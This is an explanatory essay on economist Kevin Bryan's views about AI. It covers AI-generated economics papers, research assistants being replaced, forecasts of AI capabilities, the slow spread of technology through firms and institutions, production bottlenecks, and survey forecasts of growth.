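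To see how much AI could do alone, Furman built a system called Paperwright in August 2026. *AI-Generated Economics Papers* (Furman, 2026) explains that a user types a topic, often a single line, and Claude does the rest. It chooses a question, reads the literature and writes a time-stamped analysis plan before it gets any results. Then it runs the analysis, writes the paper, sends it through simulated referees and checks every number and quotation against its source. In *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (Furman, 2026), he describes asking for a paper on Britain's minimum wage, then teaching a class and eating lunch while the system produced 90 pages in three hours.

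One of the five papers Furman had posted by then tests whether data centers raise electricity prices for households. Using permit records to date the first data center in 182 American counties, it finds no detectable change in residential prices over the next six years (an estimated fall of about 0.4%, with a standard error of 0.7). The paper gives a usable answer to a real policy question, which is a large advance on Bryan's one-shot draft of 20 months earlier. Furman warns that nobody has verified the papers and that they may contain mistakes. He hasn't submitted them anywhere, so they don't yet confirm Bryan's prediction about B-level journals. They are some evidence against Bryan's view of taste, because the system picks its own question once a person has named the topic.

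Economists should be thanking fewer research assistants if AI is already replacing them. To check, Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, had Claude read the acknowledgments of 11,718 working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The share that thanked an assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT to 37% after. Authors who published in both periods thanked assistants three to five percentage points less often afterward. The sharpest change was in the series on econometrics and methods, where only 2 of 28 papers in 2026 thanked an assistant and 8 disclosed using AI. This fits Bryan's claim that technical skill is losing value fastest, but the sample is small, and Wallsten singled out that series after looking at all the series. Outside that series, the decline didn't occur where authors disclosed AI use. Papers come out long after the research is done,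 so the data may miss the effect of the newest tools.

Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, a finance economist, took up the broader question in a lecture at Emory University. He was invited to discuss whether AI will replace research and teaching assistants, but in *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?* (2026) he asks why the question should stop there. He splits knowledge work into producing something, verifying that it is correct, and judging whether it is what we wanted. AI has made production much easier, but he still calls himself an "unabashed optimist".

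His idea of judgment is close to Bryan's idea of taste, but Bryan says less about verification. Verification may be the slowest step for Furman's 90-page paper, because a person would need far longer than three hours to check the data, code and sources. Economists who are good at finding errors could therefore remain valuable for some time, even if they no longer solve the models themselves.

### Papers that readers can question

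Bryan also expects academic papers to change. He told Justified Posteriors that within a couple of years, authors will publish their lab notes, code and data in a format that AI can read. The paper will come in several lengths, from a hundred pages for AI systems to three pages for people in a hurry, along with a version that readers can ask questions. Writing a paper takes so much more work than converting it that he sees no reason to stop at one version. He thinks readers will discuss a fixed PDF with a chatbot anyway, so authors might as well provide a better chatbot.

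Bryan has already built part of this. In August 2025 he posted a tool that turns a PDF or LaTeX file into a web page with references in the text, zoomable images and a layout that adapts to phones. Because the underlying file is plain text, he could use free models to add a summary for laypeople and a chat that cites its sources. In his demonstration, the chat did a calculation that the paper doesn't explicitly contain.

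That calculation is useful to a reader, but no author or referee has checked it. Hendrycks had found Deep Research attributing claims to him that weren't in his draft. A chat attached to a published paper could make the same mistake, and the author would appear to have approved it. Bryan's tool shows the source passage beside each answer, which makes a false attribution easier to catch. To check a new calculation, the reader would also need to see the steps.

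## How he projects progress and why he expects slow economic effects

Bryan stated his view of AI most plainly in a September 2025 thread on radiologists. He argued that AI's capabilities are better and improving faster than people think, but that its economic effects will come much more slowly. In the thread, he praised Deena Mousa's article on why radiologists still have jobs when software can read many scans well.

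Mousa gives three reasons why AI hasn't replaced radiologists in Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Most tools recognize only abnormalities common in their training data, and they often do worse outside test conditions. Regulators and insurers have been reluctant to approve or cover AI that works without a radiologist. And radiologists spend most of their time on things other than diagnosis, such as talking to patients and colleagues. The insurance rules and radiologists' other work fit Bryan's claim well, but poor performance on rare abnormalities is a limit of the technology, so radiology is a mixed example of slow institutions holding back good software.

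### Extending the trend

Bryan forecasts capabilities mostly by extending past trends. He told Justified Posteriors that anyone who drew a line on the graph after the 2020 paper on scaling laws would have predicted more or less everything since. In that paper, OpenAI researchers showed that a language model's prediction errors fall along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model).

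Nobody can tell from that curve alone which tasks the next model will manage, so Bryan defers to the people who build the models. His technical forecast for 2030 is the one that researchers inside the labs give most often, because he sees no grounds to disagree with them. He defers to them less on what a capability is worth. He thinks economists and experts in the field should estimate how much a better prediction of protein structure helps a company make a new drug.

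Labs also have better models than the public can use. In July 2025 Bryan posted about an unreleased OpenAI model that scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. Anyone who judged AI by the products available that month was judging an older generation of models.

The forecasting errors that Bryan knows of were underestimates, even though people who work at AI labs tend to believe in AI and profit from it, which could bias their forecasts upward. Everyone in his surveys, including economists, guessed too low on advanced mathematics, even though other people thought some of the projections were crazy. He complains that senior officials plan for "the AI of today plus epsilon," meaning a tiny improvement.

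### Tests on a screen and tests in a backyard

Bryan expects models to pass any test on paper or on a computer, and he was already running out of benchmark questions they couldn't answer. If developers can score a skill, they can train a model to get better at it bit by bit, which researchers call hill climbing. Fradkin countered that, in his own research, models are bad at predicting whether they can do a task and how many tokens, or chunks of text, they will need for it. Bryan replied that he knew no reason why developers couldn't train models to improve at that too. The other host, Seth Benzell, doubted that developers would bother with skills that have no economic value.

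Bryan answered that in a competitive setting, someone can profit from every weakness. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model approving payments gets one request in a thousand wrong. It makes about ten mistakes in 10,000 ordinary requests, which a bank might tolerate. But a fraudster who works out what those ten have in common will send only requests like them. Bryan's own example of an odd weakness is the map with part of the Bay of Biscay colored as land. Nobody needs to read that map, but he would be very worried about the same weakness in a financial system. He thinks there are good statistical reasons why developers will never fully remove it. This is compatible with his confidence about tests, because a test stays fixed while developers work on it, whereas an opponent can study the model before choosing the question.

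Bryan's harder tests involve robots. In the coffee test, which he attributes to Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, a robot enters three houses it has never seen, finds the ingredients and a mug, and makes a cup of coffee. Researchers in Bryan's surveys most often answer that a robot will manage this in the early 2030s. In his own fence-post test, he buys a general-purpose robot, not a special digging machine, and it digs in a fence post on a Saturday morning while he sleeps in. It has to do the job at a sensible cost, and he thinks that is quite far off. The cost requirement makes this the better economic test, because a robot that makes coffee for a million dollars could pass the coffee test without changing the labor market.

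### The Chinchilla and Navier-Stokes markers

Bryan regularly asks senior people at the labs when AI will produce a result as important to the next model as the Chinchilla scaling law. In that 2022 work, DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of training text. A smaller model trained on more text did better with the same amount of computing. The answers he gets fall between 2027 and 2029.

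He also said he would count a proof of "something like Navier-Stokes" as such a result if AI did it autonomously. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the open problem, which carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize, was whether their solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth. AI tools had produced a proof by early November 2026, along with proofs of many other open conjectures, as Goldsmith-Pinkham told his audience at Emory.

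This was early by most forecasts. According to a summary by Bazir, experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey about AI progress, had given AI a 20% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or helping significantly to solve one, by 2030. When good forecasters give events a 20% chance, about one in five should happen, so a single case doesn't discredit the panel. But it fits Bryan's remark that everyone has been guessing too low on mathematics.

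Whether the proof meets Bryan's condition depends on how much people contributed. Goldsmith-Pinkham credits AI tools, but mathematicians can steer such tools closely, by choosing the approach and throwing out bad attempts, or hardly at all. If they steered closely, the proof would be a much more impressive version of Bryan's own experience with the polytope theorem, but if they did almost no steering, it would meet his condition before the earliest year anyone at the labs gave him.

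Even then, a proof about fluids doesn't speed up AI development as Chinchilla did. Chinchilla let every lab get a better model for the same money, while a Navier-Stokes proof doesn't change how anyone trains a model. Bryan groups them because a system capable of such a proof could presumably also do research on sensors, actuators and batteries, which would improve robots and lead to automated laboratories. That is a large step, because a computer can check a formal proof cheaply, but a researcher with an idea for a battery has to build it and wait, and one with an idea for training has to pay for the training runs. The proof is therefore strong evidence about AI's reasoning but much weaker evidence about how fast it can do research that needs experiments.

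### Four stages of adoption

Bryan thinks people in California make the opposite mistake from officials and badly underrate how slowly technology spreads. He asks them why, if diffusion is easy, he could ride in a self-driving Waymo car ten years ago and still can't find one in Toronto. In his account, every technology spreads in four stages:

1. Individuals do an existing task more efficiently. A programmer writes code with AI, or a student cheats on an exam.
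2. An organization does an existing task with the new technology. Bryan asks how many have changed the way they buy software now that AI has changed how people make it, and challenges his listeners to find one.
3. An organization takes on a new task that the technology has made worthwhile. He hasn't come across a large established organization that has done this for anything important. An invented example would be an insurer that rereads every old claim for mistakes, which would have cost too much by hand.
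4. A new task also requires outsiders to change. Waymo needs regulators to act, and container shipping needed ports, railroads and truckers to handle the same box.

Fradkin objected that diffusion has sped up, since smartphones spread very fast and parts of AI have spread even faster. Adoption data support him, with nearly 40% of American adults under 65 using AI tools by late 2024. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, puts that ahead of personal computers and the internet at comparable stages. Bryan replied that this is the easy first stage. More recent figures in Goldsmith-Pinkham's lecture fit his reply. Among working-age Americans, 61% use generative AI at least sometimes, but only 14% use it daily. Workers use it in about 5% of their hours, and about a quarter of firms use AI at all.

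Fradkin also argued that people will find a way to get something as obviously good as a cure for cancer. Bryan responded with the example of Covid. "We had the vaccine in January 2020," he said, and he blamed government for the entire delay before people got it. That is unfair, because although Moderna had designed its vaccine by that January, nobody knew that it worked until trial results came in that November. Regulators could perhaps have moved faster, but much of the delay was the time needed to gather that evidence.

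Selling All Day TA, his own company's product, taught Bryan that success with universities has little to do with product quality. The head of IT is often the one who can sign the contract, and professors have no power over that decision. Bryan therefore expects companies that already sell to big institutions, such as Microsoft and Salesforce, to do very well out of AI.

Competition can get around a slow organization. Fradkin mentioned Uber, which entered cities illegally and became so popular that politicians had to allow it. Bryan accepts that new firms eventually beat old ones, but thinks it takes longer when the incumbents are rich or have a reputation like Harvard's, and that nobody can outcompete a government. He and Fradkin agreed that in 2035 all of the world's 500 leading cities will regulate self-driving cars differently from human drivers on safety. Bryan wouldn't be surprised if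 ten or more ban them outright.

### Why one slow step limits the rest

Bryan's other argument would hold even if every organization adopted AI tomorrow. Production combines inputs that depend on each other, so greatly improving one has a limited effect if the others stay the same.

The following numbers are an illustration, not Bryan's own. Suppose a drug company spends half its time finding candidate drugs and half testing them on patients. Let *A* be its speed at finding candidates and *B* its speed at testing, both starting at 1. Its output is then

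*Y* = 1/(0.5/*A* + 0.5/*B*).

If AI makes the search ten times faster, the time per drug falls from 1 to 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, so output rises to 1.82. Even if the search were instant, testing would still take 0.5, so output could never exceed 2. But if the company can partly make up for slow testing with better candidates, so that *Y* = √(*AB*), output has no ceiling.

| Speed of search (*A*), with *B* = 1 | Output if both steps are essential | Output if one can partly replace the other |
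|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 31.6 |

The argument therefore depends on how easily one input can replace another. Bryan told the podcast that growth stalls quickly if AI enters "some CES or Cobb-Douglas function," two standard formulas for production. The square root is a Cobb-Douglas function, in which a bottleneck slows growth but never stops it. CES is a family of formulas that includes both columns of the table, so his claim requires a version in which inputs are hard to replace.

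In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the growth economist Chad Jones notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times more productive. He thinks AI may well speed up growth eventually, but that weak links, the tasks that hold back output even when others improve, will slow the acceleration. The managing editor of the journal that published the essay, writing on the blog Conversable Economist (2026), describes the expected effect as modest for at least a decade or two. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use American data to quantify weak links and find that, task by task, machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers.

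Their model implies output only 4% higher by 2040, according to Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). Coey thinks this kind of model leaves out much of what is new about AI. In it, innovation improves all tasks together, whereas companies have a strong incentive to work on whatever is holding them back. In the drug example, doubling the speed of testing raises the ceiling from 2 to 4. The model also has no separate feedback loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers to add to a slowly growing human workforce. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

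Bryan's point about incentives applies best to technical bottlenecks such as batteries. It applies less well to a city council's ban on self-driving cars, because better cars won't necessarily persuade the council to lift it. His forecast of slow economic effects is therefore more likely to be right where the bottleneck is political. He doesn't claim to know how strong the bottlenecks in science and robotics are, and thinks measuring them would be incredibly valuable.

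### The growth forecast and the surveys

At a lab a couple of years before the interview, computer scientists asked Bryan and several other economists how much AI would add to productivity in the short run. He recalled that they answered "maybe 1% per year" through 2030, or a bit less. He said in 2026 that the economists had been right so far.

A rough calculation also suggests that AI has raised productivity only slightly so far. A review cited by The Economist, in an article The Nightly republished as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, found that AI's average gain in real workplaces is 15–30%. People use AI for 5% of working hours, so the total gain is 0.75–1.5%, or 0.2–0.4% a year since ChatGPT appeared. The Economist's own estimate for the past year was 0.25–0.5 percentage points, which it called almost certainly too generous. Imas also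 finds, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, that gains in individual tasks haven't convincingly reached the national statistics. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, was more hopeful and wrote in the Financial Times of a "productivity revival," but Fortune (2026) reports that he cautioned that only several more periods of sustained growth could confirm the trend.

Bryan also relies on surveys, including a detailed one he co-wrote. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public about growth and jobs. On the podcast, he said the middle forecasts were that AI would add about one point a year to both productivity and growth, and that labor force participation, the share of adults who work or look for work, would fall about half a point a year faster. The published medians for economists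 show smaller effects.

| Measure | Economists' median | Official and private baselines |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Productivity growth by 2030 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Productivity growth by 2050 | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Labor force participation, 2030 | 61.0% | 62.4% (2025–2029 average) |
| Labor force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 62.1% |

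The extra growth is 0.5 points by 2030 and 0.8 points in the long run, and the extra productivity growth is only 0.4 points. Participation falls by about 0.3 points a year up to 2030, including the effect of an aging population. These published figures support Bryan's case for slow effects better than his own summary does. The two may differ because he was speaking from memory and has worked on two surveys.

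Bryan was right that economists and AI experts hardly differ on the technology. Economists put the chance of at least moderate progress by 2030 at 61%, and AI experts put it at 62%. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days. Most of the disagreement was about how such AI would affect the economy, and Bryan doesn't defer to the labs on that question as he does on the technology.

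Fradkin, who took part in the surveys, wondered whether the economists were mostly friends of the project rather than skeptics. Bryan replied that the selection rules are public and that plenty of skeptics have published on AI, but he conceded that people choose whether to take part. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, but their final sample has 69 economists, only two of them from the group of Nobel laureates and other famous names. They reweighted the answers by experience and region, but this can't recover the opinions of people who didn't want to take an eight-hour survey about AI.

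Economists' and AI experts' growth forecasts differ most in the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance. If it happens, their median forecast for growth around 2050 is 3.5% a year, while the AI experts' is 5.3%. Over 20 years, an economy would double at the lower rate and nearly triple at the higher one.

Bryan and his hosts call this "Phil World," after Phil Trammell, an economist who studies very rapid growth and is another of the survey's authors. With Korinek, Trammell has reviewed models in which AI automates both production and research, so that more output can be invested in more machines and ideas, which raise output again. Benzell has suggested to Trammell that societies might save too little for this to happen. Trammell replied that eventually one country will save, accumulate capital and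 overwhelm the rest. Bryan said that with cheap robots that can do nearly everything, a forecast of 1% growth in 2050 would be "a little crazy," because it is hard to write down a model with bottlenecks that strong. Banning the robots is one way growth could still be that slow.

### If AI does the research

Bryan's review of seven books on AI, published in the Journal of Economic Literature in 2026, covers the gap between these scenarios. The books range from Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *The Second Machine Age* (2014) to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Bryan had to persuade the journal to include. He finds economists good at explaining how firms use AI and who benefits, but of little help on the transformative scenarios that many AI researchers consider plausible. *Kevin Bryan on the economic impacts of AI* (2025), a blog post about the draft, quotes his argument that Aschenbrenner's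 view of the future is closer to that of typical AI researchers than more cautious accounts are. He writes that economists who want to be heard have to understand that view. He lists questions they haven't answered, such as how to tax an economy in which capital takes a growing share of income, and which early signs would show that growth was taking off.

Bryan most wants to read a book about AI's effect on science, including robotics and AI research itself. "That's the whole game," he told the podcast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey results, reports that the economists also thought AI had the most potential to raise growth through research and development.

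In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The group now thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. The forecast is mostly about technology, a subject on which Bryan would defer to the labs, and its date for automated research is at the early end of the range he heard from them. If the forecast is right, the 14% chance that economists gave the rapid scenario was too low. Bryan's ceiling of 1% a year could still hold through 2030, because companies and regulators would have only two or three years to respond.

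In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published that same month, Furman estimated that building data centers had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large." That is what Bryan predicted for these years. But it is weak evidence against the AI Futures Project's forecasts, because automated AI research would start inside a few labs that are far too small to affect national productivity figures.
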